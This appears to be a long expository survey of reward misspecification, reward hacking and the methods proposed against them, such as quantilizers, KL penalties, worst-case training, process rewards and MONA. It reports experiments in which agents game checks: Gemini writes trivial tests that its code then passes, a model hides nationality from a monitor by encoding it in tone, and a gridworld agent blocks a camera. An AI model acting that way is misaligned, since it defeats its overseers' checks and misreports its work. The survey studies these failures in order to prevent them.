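With a heavy tail, the agent can get the same gain with a smaller KL divergence by picking more extreme outputs, which isn't possible with a light tail. The chi-squared penalty works only if the proxy has a finite variance under the reference policy. If the probability fell only as fast as 1/s^1.5, the variance would be infinite, and the chi-squared divergence needed for the same gain would also shrink towards zero as the scores grew.

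The name "catastrophic Goodhart" refers to Goodhart's law, which says that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The outcome is milder than the name suggests if the true reward is light-tailed, because a policy with a tiny KL divergence from the reference policy must then earn about as much true reward as the reference policy does. The designer gets a huge proxy score, but the model is roughly the same as the one they started with.

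The theorem also proves only that such policies exist. With a fixed penalty weight, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that training raises both the score and the divergence, and it may also bring real improvement. They are more worried about developers who adjust the weight to hold the divergence near a target. Once a few extreme outputs supply most of the score, the agent loses little by letting its ordinary answers get worse. If this reduces the divergence of those answers, the extreme outputs can diverge more without exceeding the target.

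Real reward models don't look heavy-tailed so far. Kwa and colleagues used two, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. The scores were mostly close to a normal distribution, although the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. Samples give little information about the extreme tail, so they also searched for high-scoring strings with a method for attacking language models. Using the best string 1% of the time would create a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the reference policy and raise the average score by less than 0.03, though a stronger search might find a string that raises it more.

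Light-tailed error doesn't guarantee a good result either. Kwa and colleagues prove that the true reward grows without limit as the designer relaxes the KL penalty, but only for the case where the proxy's error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper bound. Suppose the reward model scores very good and very bad answers perfectly but is noisy on middling ones. Its errors average to zero at every level of quality, yet nearly all the highest scores go to middling answers whose scores were raised by noise. This kind of dependence between error and quality may explain why, in experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in 2023, the true reward eventually fell as training on the proxy continued.

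### Sampling from the best fraction

A designer can also limit how much more often the agent takes any particular action than the reference policy does. Jessica Taylor, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed this for an agent she called a quantilizer. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), motivates this limit with the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

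A quantilizer ranks the reference policy's possible actions by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of them at random in proportion to their reference probabilities. If the old controller varied its schedules at random, a designer using q = 1% could draw 1,000 schedules from it, keep the ten with the lowest predicted meter readings, and run one of them at random.

Keeping a fraction q can multiply the probability of an action by at most 1/q. For any cost C that is never negative, it follows that

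$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[C] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[C]$$

The designer doesn't have to know what C is. If the old controller picks a schedule that ruins the compressor on one day in a million, a quantilizer with q = 1% picks one at most 100 times as often, or one day in 10,000. By the same limit, the strange string would go from one answer in a billion to at most one in ten million, and would add at most 0.0001 to the average score.

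This quantilizer is 4.6 nats from the reference policy, about thirty times as far as the agent that writes the strange string in 1% of its answers. An agent can stay close to the reference policy on average and still make one rare output far more likely. The quantilizer moves further from the reference policy but spreads the change over many outputs.

The price is a lower proxy reward. If proxy rewards follow a normal distribution under the reference policy, the trade-off is as follows:

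| Fraction kept | Average gain in proxy reward (standard deviations) | Largest possible increase in any cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.75 | 10 times |
| 1% | 2.67 | 100 times |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 1,000 times |

Each tenfold increase in the possible harm brings a smaller gain than the last. The limit also applies to excellent actions, so an excellent schedule that the old controller would choose once in a million days stays almost as rare as a ruinous one. The bound weakens if the agent quantilizes at every step. Keeping the better half of the actions at each of 20 steps can multiply the probability of a particular sequence by 2²⁰, or about a million. To keep the original bound, the designer has to rank whole plans instead of individual actions.

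### When the reference policy is an imitation

For a language model, the reference policy is usually a model that has learned to predict human text. The designer trusts people, at least to avoid certain disasters, but the model only imitates them. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that an agent can stay close to such a model without behaving like the people it imitates.

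Suppose a human operator ran the office building for ten years and would never shut off the ventilation while people were inside. The designer trains an imitator on the operator's logs. One day is hotter than any in the logs. The logs don't rule out that the operator would shut off the ventilation in such heat, so the imitator assigns this a probability of one in a thousand. An agent that shuts it off with the same probability is at distance zero from the imitator by any measure, but its KL divergence from the operator is infinite, because the operator would never do this. Training made the operator's behaviour likely under the imitator, but it didn't limit what else is likely under it.

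The full argument rests on four premises:

- In unfamiliar situations, a careful imitator gives some probability to behaviour that the person would never show.
- An agent in training can find this behaviour and make it common at a small cost in KL divergence.
- The imitator is especially slow to rule out simple behaviour, meaning behaviour that a short computer program can produce.
- Policies that earn nearly the maximum proxy reward are simple in this sense.

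The conclusion matters only if nearly maximal proxy reward is also harmful. Cohen and colleagues take this premise from an earlier argument that a very capable agent could secure its reward permanently only by preventing people from interfering with it.

Their theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the person and halves a hypothesis's initial weight for each extra bit in its program. For any hypothesis about the operator, there is another one that makes the same predictions until some new event E happens, such as the first day above 42°C, and then predicts that the operator will maximise the proxy reward. The logs can't separate the two, because E has never happened. The second program is longer by

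$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v) + d$$

bits, where K is the length of the shortest program that describes the proxy reward U, the event E or a number v that sets how high a reward the agent aims for, and d is a constant. (In the theorem, v is the target multiplied by the imitator's probability for the history so far.) The imitator therefore reserves at least a share of 2^(−Δ) of its belief for switches of this kind. An agent that makes the switch pays at most Δ bits of KL divergence in total, however long it goes on maximising afterwards. If Δ were only 20 bits, the share would be about one in a million, and the agent would pay 13.9 nats once. A realistic program would be longer, but the agent would still pay for it only once.

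More data helps very little. It makes the remaining new events harder to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest one grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

They tested parts of the argument on Mixtral, a nearly state-of-the-art open language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the original Mixtral served as both the reference policy and the student. After each of the student's replies, the agent earned between 0 and 1 points for how positive the reply sounded. Because this reward is bounded, heavy tails can't be the problem. The agent's architecture enforced a hard limit of 10 or 20 nats on its total KL divergence over each 256-token episode.

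When allowed 20 nats of KL divergence from the reference policy, the agent, acting as the teacher, learned to send empty messages. The student soon sent empty replies too, each of which counts as neutral and earns 0.5 points. The first few empty messages used much of the allowed divergence. After that, the reference policy also predicted silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less reliably. GPT-3.5, acting as a judge, preferred the original model's conversations in 84.7% of comparisons with the 10-nat agents and 88.7% with the 20-nat agents.

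A budget of 10 nats is roughly enough to make something that happens in one of every 22,000 conversations happen every time. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from human text than from the model of that text. Their doubt is a guess about the training data, because nobody can measure the agent's distance from the people who wrote it.

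The experiment supports the second and third premises, and the first if the guess is right. It doesn't test the fourth, because silence is simple whatever the agent is rewarded for. It also doesn't compare familiar and unfamiliar situations, which is where the theory predicts the difference will arise. More practically, the total KL divergence matters more than the divergence per token. When the researchers made episodes longer without raising the 20-nat budget, the share of empty messages rose, although the divergence per token fell.

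Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator instead. It keeps every model of the person that remains plausible and assigns each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. Suppose three plausible models of the operator put the probability of a low chiller setting at 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and that of a high setting at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The pessimistic imitator chooses the low setting with probability 0.5 and the high setting with probability 0.3, and it asks a person for help with the remaining probability, 0.2. As long as one of the plausible models is correct, no action is more likely under this imitator than under the operator. An agent within 10 nats of the imitator is then also within 10 nats of the operator.

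The agent needs help less often as data accumulates, but someone has to be available to give it. The exact method is also impossible to compute, and Cohen and colleagues could not test it. They suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate it, but where a catastrophe is possible, they wouldn't rely on one without a strong argument that it covered all the important possibilities.

### Training against the worst true reward

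The designer may trust the reference policy but not know how the proxy could be wrong. In the worst-case training of Liu and colleagues, an imaginary adversary looks at the possible true rewards that have correlation r with the proxy and picks the one under which the agent's current behaviour scores lowest. The agent then adjusts to that reward, and the cycle repeats. The adversary's best choice has an exact formula, so the method needs little beyond ORPO's discriminator.

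In a second version, the adversary can only choose positive weights on a list of known features, which for the merging cars are speed, acceleration and the gaps between cars. This rules out bizarre true rewards, and the weights show which feature the agent is neglecting.

The table gives average true rewards over five training runs, where higher is better. Liu and colleagues ran the reference policy, ORPO and the agents themselves, so some figures differ from those of Laidlaw and colleagues.

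| Environment | Reference policy | ORPO | ORPO with a better-trained discriminator | Worst case | Worst case, known features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −799 | −750 | −675 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.06 | −11.01 | −9.90 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.3 | −48.2 | – |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | – | 16.32 | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 7.96 | 8.24 | – |

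The worst-case agents beat the reference policy in all five environments. ORPO scored higher than the basic worst-case method in three of them, but scored below the reference policy in the pandemic simulation.

The worst-case scores are less reassuring. In traffic, the worst-case agent scored −268 standard deviations, against −19,600 for ORPO. But the reference policy scores 0 on this measure by definition, so an agent that perfectly optimised its worst case could never score below 0. Training evidently found only a rough approximation of such an agent. With known features, the worst-case score was positive in both environments where the researchers tried it, at 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic. The scores fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when the adversary could use the features of the true reward, some of which the proxy lacked, so the protection depends on the designer listing the right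 features.

The designer also has to choose r. On the tomato grid, agents trained with r between 0.2 and 0.6 earned between 6.65 and 8.24. With r at 0.1 or above 0.6, they earned about 1 or less, below the reference policy's 5.96. In traffic, where r ranged from 0.1 to 0.8, only agents trained with r at 0.3 or 0.4 beat the reference policy. Liu and colleagues chose the r with the best worst-case score, which was 0.3 in traffic. But changing r also changes which true rewards count as possible, so worst-case scores at different values of r may not be comparable. When there is no better information, Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate value, around 0.3 to 0.4.

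### When the reference policy is weak or unsafe

All of these methods use the reference policy as the standard. If the old controller lets the air in a basement meeting room go stale on 2% of days, a quantilizer that keeps the best 10% of that controller's schedules may let it go stale on up to 20% of days without violating the guarantee. An anchor would even penalise an agent for opening the vent if the old controller never did.

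Some guarantees exclude this problem by assumption. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) studies agents that stay close to an imitation of an expert, and it assumes that the expert's return is within a small amount ε of the best possible return.

Improving on a weak reference policy also requires a large divergence from it. Suppose the reference policy does the right thing 1% of the time. An agent that always does the right thing has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 99, and so does an agent that always does some equally rare wrong thing. A designer who allows the first agent's behavior therefore also allows the second's, and only the proxy can steer the agent towards the right one. Even when the reference policy is good, staying close to it limits how much the agent can improve. Cohen and colleagues expect their own proposal to allow performance somewhat above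 human level, but not the best an agent could achieve.

### Correcting the proxy with preferences

A weak reference policy can still be useful for comparison. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, by Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, uses one to find errors in the proxy reward. The designer trains an agent on the proxy, and a person compares the agent's runs with the reference policy's. The method then adds a learned correction g to the proxy reward, trains the agent again, and repeats the process.

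In the cooling example, the first agent turns the fans off from noon and earns 90 points, while the old controller earns 0. The person prefers the old controller's afternoon, so the proxy ranks the two runs in the wrong order. The correction could fix this by taking more than 90 points from the agent's run or adding more than 90 to the old controller's. Adding points would reward everything the old controller did that afternoon, including its bad timing of the chiller.

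The method is therefore designed to correct the proxy mainly by subtracting reward. It fits g to the preferences as usual, but adds two penalties. One keeps g near zero on both runs when the proxy already ranks them correctly. The other keeps g near zero on the preferred run when the proxy ranks them incorrectly. Both penalties fade over time, so enough evidence can still override them. When the researchers removed the penalties, the corrected reward did overvalue the reference policy's mistakes, and training became less stable.

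They tested the method on the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato simulations, with three training runs each. The alternatives included learning a reward from preferences alone and training on the uncorrected proxy with the best of Laidlaw and colleagues' penalties. In every simulation except traffic, the method beat every alternative by a statistically significant margin in at least one round of feedback. After the first round, no alternative significantly beat it in any simulation. Agents trained on the corrected proxy also outperformed the reference policy in all four. The method still matched or beat the alternatives when the reference policy was a randomly initialised network, even though staying close to such a policy would be useless.

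These tests simulated preferences from the true reward with some random noise, so the preferences lacked the systematic errors that human evaluators make when they see only part of a result. The method also needs a reference policy that is safe to run, and it has to run the flawed agent to find out what is wrong with it. This does no harm in a simulator, but in an occupied building people would be uncomfortably hot for the afternoon.

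The paper's proof that the corrected reward is not hackable applies once the trained policy stops changing between rounds. It assumes noiseless preferences, a corrected reward that fits all of them, and an agent that optimises that reward exactly. The standard is also low, because the agent only has to match the reference policy. An agent that slows the fans all afternoon beats the old controller by 10 points of true reward, and one that times the chiller better beats it by 30. If the person only compares each run with the old controller's, both agents win, and the designer can't learn from the answers that the proxy ranks the two agents in the wrong order.

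Even a corrected proxy can be unsafe to optimise indefinitely. When the researchers trained new agents on the final corrected rewards for longer than before, performance held up or improved in the traffic and pandemic simulations but eventually deteriorated in the glucose simulation.

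## What happens when the reward pays for actions instead of results?

Designers can't compare the cooling agent's afternoon with the old controller's until the afternoon ends. Other results take longer, happen rarely or leave nothing to measure. A compressor may take a year to wear out, and nobody records the complaint an office worker decides not to make. Designers therefore often reward proxy actions, such as switching off fans, which they can count immediately.

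Training is also slow when success is rare. Suppose a task takes ten choices between two options, and only the fully correct sequence earns a point. An agent that starts out choosing randomly succeeds about once in 1,024 attempts and learns nothing from the others. If every correct choice earns a point, the first attempt earns about 5 points on average, and the agent can start to improve.

An agent rewarded for actions may collect the reward without ever producing the result. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) quotes a warning about this from Sutton and Barto's 1998 textbook on reinforcement learning, in which they advise against using the reward to tell an agent how to reach its goal.

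### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. According to Marklund and colleagues, the agent earned a reward for moving closer to the goal rather than for reaching it. It learned to circle the goal at varying distances, earning reward indefinitely without completing the task.

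Suppose the bicycle starts 10 metres from the goal, and the agent gets 1 point for each metre it moves closer and no penalty for moving away. Riding straight to the goal earns 10 points and ends the episode. A loop that takes the bicycle 5 metres closer and then 5 metres away again earns 5 points per lap, so the agent has 15 points after three laps and can keep going. Without discounting or a time limit, a bonus for arriving doesn't fix this, because enough laps earn more than any bonus.

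The fix is to penalize retreat. If the agent loses 1 point for each metre of retreat, a lap earns 5 − 5 = 0. With discounting, a small incentive to circle remains, because the approach comes before the retreat. At γ = 0.9 and one metre per step, the approach adds 4.10 points and the retreat subtracts 2.42, so a lap still earns 1.68. Potential-based shaping removes this incentive by making a lap earn as much as standing still for the same time.

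*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traces several well-known bugs in shaped rewards to bonuses that were not potential-based, that is, not computed from the change in a fixed function of the state. It also proves that any such bonus can change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

### A small payment can be enough

Marklund and colleagues use a three-state example to show that a small bonus for a useful step can lead to the worst possible result. In a version for the office building, the chiller normally runs, and each hour there is a 1% chance that the agent can shut it down for a service. The agent loses 1 point for each hour of shutdown. Once the chiller is shut down, the agent either lets the service go ahead, which earns 20 points in the next hour, or keeps the chiller shut down and waits.

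The best policy is to let every service go ahead. A full cycle takes 102 hours on average and earns 19 points, or 0.19 per hour. Suppose the designer wants to encourage servicing and gives 1 point for each hour of shutdown instead of deducting 1. The full cycle then earns 21 points, or 0.21 per hour, but keeping the chiller shut down earns 1 point per hour. The agent therefore never lets a service finish, and its true reward is −1 per hour, the worst possible. A reward of 0.2 points per hour of shutdown, 1% of the reward for a completed service, would have been enough to cause this.

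Marklund and colleagues describe such a proxy as conflating reward and value. Let V*(s) be the value of a state, meaning the total by which the best policy's future rewards from state s are expected to exceed its long-run average. A proxy R̃ conflates the true reward R with V* to degree β if, for some positive c and some constant k,

$$c\tilde{R} + k = (1-\beta)R + \beta V_*$$

The paper proves that for any fixed β above 0, the agent in its example ends up with a true reward of −1 per step if the final prize is large enough and the opportunities are rare enough.

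The theorem covers only this example, but it suggests two warning signs for other tasks. One is that the agent can't often reach high-reward states. The other is that some state on the way there has a low true reward but is easy to stay in or return to. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder that is rewarded when a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. A cured patient leaves and brings no further reward, so the therapist earns the most reward by prompting one-minute successes forever.

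Designers can also reward the means to a goal without intending to. A common way to learn a reward is to ask people which of two short clips of behaviour they prefer. This method assumes that the preference depends only on the rewards within each clip, but people also prefer clips that end in a promising position. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge by the optimal value function, V*, then unlimited comparisons of single moves produce a learned reward equal to V* plus a constant, so it reflects value instead of the original reward.

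In a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and others, an agent played the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to climb a ladder to get a key. The learned reward function rewarded the agent for being at the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed there indefinitely.

*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a remedy that models a person's choice as depending on both the rewards in a clip and the value of its final state. The trainer learns the reward and value functions separately and can then train the agent on the reward alone. Separating them perfectly may be too difficult, though, and in the three-state example a small amount of value left in the learned reward is enough to cause the failure.

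Another option is to reward the change in value, so that an agent waiting at the top of the ladder receives no reward. Rewarding the exact advantage over the best policy preserves the best policies. But according to Marklund and colleagues, Knox and others found in 2024 that agents trained on learned approximations of this advantage did poorly in several environments.

### Scoring the steps of a language model's reasoning

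A language model solves a maths problem by writing a series of steps, but a checker usually marks only the final answer. If the model writes nine good steps and makes a mistake in the tenth, training on the outcome discourages all ten equally. A process reward model scores each step instead. Human labels for every step are expensive, so some researchers score a step by the estimated probability that the model will reach the right answer from there. Setlur and colleagues note that using such scores as rewards for reinforcement learning had improved results by only 1–2% over rewarding the outcome.

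They propose paying for progress. A separate policy μ, the prover, serves as the reference policy. Let Q^μ(s_h, a_h) be the probability that the prover reaches the right answer if it takes over after step a_h. The reward for the step is the change in this probability, which is the advantage over the prover:

$$A^{\mu}(s_h, a_h) = Q^{\mu}(s_h, a_h) - Q^{\mu}(s_{h-1}, a_{h-1})$$

If a step raises the prover's chance of success from 30% to 55%, its reward is 0.25. If the next step contains an error that lowers the chance to 10%, its reward is −0.45. A good step is therefore rewarded even if the solution later fails. To avoid running the prover during training, the researchers had it complete many partial solutions beforehand and trained a network, the process advantage verifier, to predict the results. The model in training, π, learns from Q^π + αA^μ, where Q^π is its chance of reaching the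 right final answer, A^μ is the change in the prover's chance of success, and α is the weight on that change.

Rewarding progress works better than rewarding a prover's chance of success. Suppose a strong prover solves a problem 95% of the time from any reasonable starting point. A model that merely restates the question would get 0.95 if rewarded for the prover's chance of success, but zero if rewarded for progress. In training, a model rewarded with a strong prover's chance of success produced only rephrasings of the question.

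A prover identical to the model in training adds nothing, because training on the outcome already uses the model's own advantages. A prover that is too weak fails whichever step the model takes, and one that is too strong succeeds regardless, so in both cases the advantages are close to zero. One way to adjust the prover's strength is to build it from K attempts by the model and count it as successful if any attempt is right. If the model succeeds with probability p, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. The table shows the gap between such provers' success rates after a good step and after a bad one.

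| Model's chance after the bad and the good step | Gap at K = 1 | Gap at K = 4 | Gap at K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| 1% and 3% | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.35 |

On the easier problem, a prover with 32 attempts almost always succeeds after either step, so limiting it to 4 attempts shows the difference between the steps more clearly. On the harder problem, 32 attempts work better.

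A large gap is not enough, because the prover may assign high advantages to steps that are bad for the model. Setlur and colleagues prove a lower bound on the improvement from each update. The bound rises with the variance of the prover's advantages and falls when they conflict with the model's. A prover weaker than the model can meet both conditions. In the reinforcement learning experiments, a 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter models, even though both models outperformed it within a few updates.

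Models trained with step rewards were more than 7% more accurate on a standard set of maths problems than models trained on the outcome alone, and they learned about six times as efficiently. (The paper's abstract says more than 6% and five to six times.) The models trained with step rewards also solved some problems that the starting model had not solved in 256 attempts. Setlur and colleagues present this as the first significant evidence that step rewards from a trained verifier help reinforcement learning. The evidence comes from two sizes of one model family, on problems whose final answers a simple program can check.

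### When agents game their step rewards

Step rewards alone don't stop an agent from planning across steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the sum of rewards, so an agent may use an early step to make later rewards easier to collect. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this multi-step reward hacking. They built three environments to provoke it.

In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash writes ten tests for a programming task and then writes the program. Another model scores the tests on whether they are valid and correct, but not on whether they cover the whole problem. The program's reward depends on how many of the tests it passes. Under ordinary training, Gemini learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same right answer, and then programs that passed them without solving the task. The measured reward rose, but the programs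 scored low on a separate set of good tests.

In the second environment, the model rewrites a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicts the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. A monitor penalises any reference to nationality. The model learned to describe the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, and to base its decision on the tone. It scored higher than it could have without using nationality, and its performance dropped sharply when the researchers changed only the nationalities.

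This shows that a model can learn to hide information from a monitor, but it doesn't show that the monitor's penalty caused the hiding. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still didn't mention nationality and still encoded it in the tone.

In the third environment, a small gridworld, the agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects this. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with a box and then pushed both boxes into the hole.

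Farquhar and colleagues' remedy is myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, or MONA. A MONA agent ignores future rewards and, in state s_i, chooses the action a_i that maximises only

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only if the overseer approves of each step.

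Suppose the cooling agent can order a recalibration in the morning that makes the thermometer read two degrees too low. In the afternoon it switches the fans off, and the readings still look comfortable. Ordinary training would use the afternoon's reward to reinforce the morning's order, whereas MONA rewards the order based only on what the building manager thinks of it that morning. This works even if the manager doesn't recognise the trick, as long as the recalibration doesn't look useful to them.

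MONA prevented the hack in all three environments, and in the two with language models it used the same rewards as ordinary training. In the programming task, its measured reward was lower than ordinary training's, but it did better on the good tests. In the loan task, it scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference.

The experiments are small and deliberately artificial. The two language-model tasks have only two steps each, and in the programming task the model was prompted to act as a bad programmer because it otherwise performed too well to improve much.

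MONA also doesn't address tricks that fit into a single step. A model can write a program that recognises the expected tests and prints the right answers. An agent can persuade its overseer that a bad action is good, and letting it explain its actions makes this more likely. The designer therefore has to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge.

The overseer also has to judge an action without seeing its consequences. Farquhar and colleagues tested a setup in which approval did depend on consequences. After the model rewrote each application, a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision, and they used the result as the approval. The model again learned to signal nationality through tone, this time to the frozen copy.

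Setlur and colleagues' step rewards have a similar structure because they depend on how well a fixed prover finishes the solution. This dependence should do little harm when a reliable checker grades the final answers. But if the checker accepted some of the prover's wrong answers, any step that helped the prover reach them would count as progress.

### How many bits a safe outcome reward needs

Marklund and colleagues make a broader argument against rewarding outcomes in their 2026 paper on catastrophe. They consider an agent capable enough to know its environment and find the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The proxy depends only on the outcome, and the designer specifies it once, before the agent acts. They ask how much the designer would have to convey about the true reward to keep such an agent safe.

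The answer depends on three quantities. The safety threshold V† is the lowest expected true reward that isn't catastrophic, on a scale where outcomes range from −1 to 1. V̄₊ is the best expected score from maximising a reward unrelated to the designer's wishes, with bad outcomes counted as 0. The attainability p̄ is the probability that a capable agent could bring about one exact outcome if it tried, averaged over possible environments, for the outcome where this is easiest. The theorem says that if the agent's expected true reward is at least V†, then

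$$I(R; \tilde{R}) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\bar{p}}\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(\bar{V}_+)\big)$$

The left side is the mutual information between the true reward and the proxy, which is roughly how many bits the designer must convey about the true reward. Bern(x) is a coin that lands heads with probability x, so the last factor is the KL divergence between two such coins.

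If V† is 0.5 and V̄₊ is 0.001, the divergence is about 4 bits. If the attainability is one in a million, the designer needs at least 4 million bits, and if it is one in a trillion, at least 4 trillion. Identifying a single safe outcome takes few bits, but the agent may be unable to attain it, so the designer in effect has to list enough safe outcomes to include one the agent can attain.

The theorem relies on two independence assumptions. The first is that the true reward carries no information about which outcomes are attainable. The second is that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, so knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. The second assumption is hard to accept for real preferences. Someone who is comfortable at 22.0°C is almost certainly comfortable at 22.1°C, so a single sentence about temperature describes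 the value of a vast number of outcomes. A designer whose preferences have structure might need far fewer bits, but the theorem doesn't give a number for that case.

The bound is also large only when the attainability is small, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the attainability is tiny but don't measure it. Their model leaves out two cases that they name as open problems: designers who keep correcting the proxy while the agent works, and systems that stop training early and then run with fixed parameters, as many language models do.

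A second theorem shows that limiting an agent's capability can help. Some combination of proxy and KL penalty makes the agent do better than the best policy chosen without any information, however few bits the designer conveys. The theorem assumes only that such uninformed policies sometimes differ in quality.

Neither theorem shows that rewarding actions is safe. An overseer who judges actions can also be wrong, and the paper doesn't calculate how many bits it takes to describe good actions. The safety case for judging actions is only that an agent that gets no reward for distant results has less reason to look for strange ways of controlling them.

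### What the judge has to recognise

The same restriction can rule out excellent strategies. AlphaGo, a Go program trained on the results of its games, once played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that an agent trained with MONA could find such a move, because a human overseer would not have predicted its value.

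The agent can still exceed the overseer's ability, because judging a plan is usually easier than devising one. A building manager who would never have thought of cooling the building at night can see why it might save power. But if a schedule works for reasons the manager can't follow, the agent has no incentive to learn it.

Judges can also be wrong about which steps are useful. Setlur and colleagues argue against scoring reasoning steps by whether they are mathematically correct or relevant, because a model may need repetitive or even incorrect steps to find the answer. Their step rewards supplement the outcome reward.

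A designer can balance the two approaches by counting actual rewards for the next M steps and using the overseer's approval for everything after that. The cooling agent might be rewarded for the metered savings over the next two hours plus the manager's opinion of the building's condition at the end of them. In the camera gridworld, increasing M compensated for noisy approval and generally improved performance, but also made the agent block the camera more often.

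The approval itself can also depend on outcomes to different degrees:

- The most cautious overseer approves an action only if it would help them finish the task themselves.
- A less restrictive overseer predicts how useful the action will be when the agent continues, which is how Farquhar and colleagues interpret the approval in their main language-model experiments.
- Delegating the prediction to a better forecaster, such as a prediction market, allows more strategies. But forecasters may predict a high reward because they expect a hack, without telling the overseer.
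- If the overseer runs the agent's whole plan in the real environment and pays for the result, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

Where the measure of success is reliable, as in Go, rewarding results gives the agent the most freedom at little risk. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA is most valuable where outcome measures are flawed and the designer can't rely on anyone to catch every hack. In January 2025, they advised against using it on the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first, because developers could probably still detect and fix reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm.

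## How are risk and reward shared between designer and agent?

A reward that depends on results also depends on luck. If a cooling agent's reward is the negative of the meter reading, it gets a lower reward in a heat wave, whatever it does. Economists have studied this problem in the context of paying people, who dislike such risk and want compensation for bearing it.

### The linear contract

A linear contract pays a worker a fixed sum f plus a share β of the result q:

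$$w = f + \beta q, \qquad q = a + \varepsilon$$

The result is the worker's effort a plus luck ε, which has mean zero and variance σ². The employer sees the result but not the effort. Georgiadis, in *Module 4*, of his course notes on information economics, derives the best share for normally distributed luck, an effort cost of ca²/2 and a worker with risk aversion r. To this worker, a risky wage is worth its average minus r/2 times its variance. The worker therefore chooses the effort that maximises

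$$f + \beta a - \tfrac{1}{2}c a^2 - \tfrac{1}{2} r \beta^2 \sigma^2$$

which is a = β/c. The risk term doesn't contain a, so risk doesn't change how hard the worker works. It does make the job less attractive, and the employer has to raise f until the worker accepts. The employer thus ends up paying for both the effort and the risk, and keeps most when

$$\beta^* = \frac{1}{1 + r c \sigma^2}$$

With r = 2, c = 1 and σ² = 2, the best share is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.20. The worker then puts in an effort of 0.2, although an effort of 1 would be best if the employer could order it. The contract creates a surplus of 0.10, compared with 0.50 in that ideal case. Raising the share to 1 would increase effort to 1, but the worker would want 2 units of extra pay for the risk, four times the ideal surplus.

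Other contracts can do better in theory. Georgiadis describes one, devised by the economist James Mirrlees, that pays a high wage unless the result falls below a very low threshold, in which case it pays much less. If luck is normally distributed, this contract gets close to the ideal because the worker works hard to avoid the penalty and almost never suffers it. But the contract depends on the exact distribution of luck, and in a job that runs over time, a worker can stop working once they have passed the threshold.

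*On the Performance of Linear Contracts* (Bose, Pal and Sappington, 2007) found that the best linear contract earns at least 90% of the profit of an optimal contract in a broad class of settings, as long as effort isn't too unproductive. The example above can't meet the paper's conditions, since the linear contract yields 0.10 there and Mirrlees's yields nearly 0.50.

### What a benchmark adds

The employer can reduce the risk by subtracting a benchmark, such as the result of a similar worker in the same market. If the benchmark has the same variance as the worker's luck and a correlation of 0.9 with it, the best weight on the benchmark is 0.9. This reduces the variance from 2 to (1 − 0.9²) × 2 = 0.38. The best share then rises from 0.20 to 1/(1 + 0.76), or about 0.57, and the surplus rises from 0.10 to 0.28.

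Subtracting the whole benchmark, with a weight of 1, is nearly as good here and gives a share of 0.56. But subtracting a poor benchmark can increase the variance. At a correlation of 0.3, the variance rises from the original 2 to 2.8 for the difference between the two results, and the best share falls to 0.15.

The general rule is the informativeness principle, which Bengt Holmström and Steven Shavell published separately in 1979. As Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, puts it, an additional signal y is valuable if and only if it carries information about what the worker did beyond what the result x already reveals. The signal is worthless if the joint probability of the two splits into

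$$f(x, y \mid e) = g(x \mid e)\, h(y \mid x)$$

where e is the worker's effort. Once the employer knows x, the distribution of y is then the same for a hard worker as for a lazy one.

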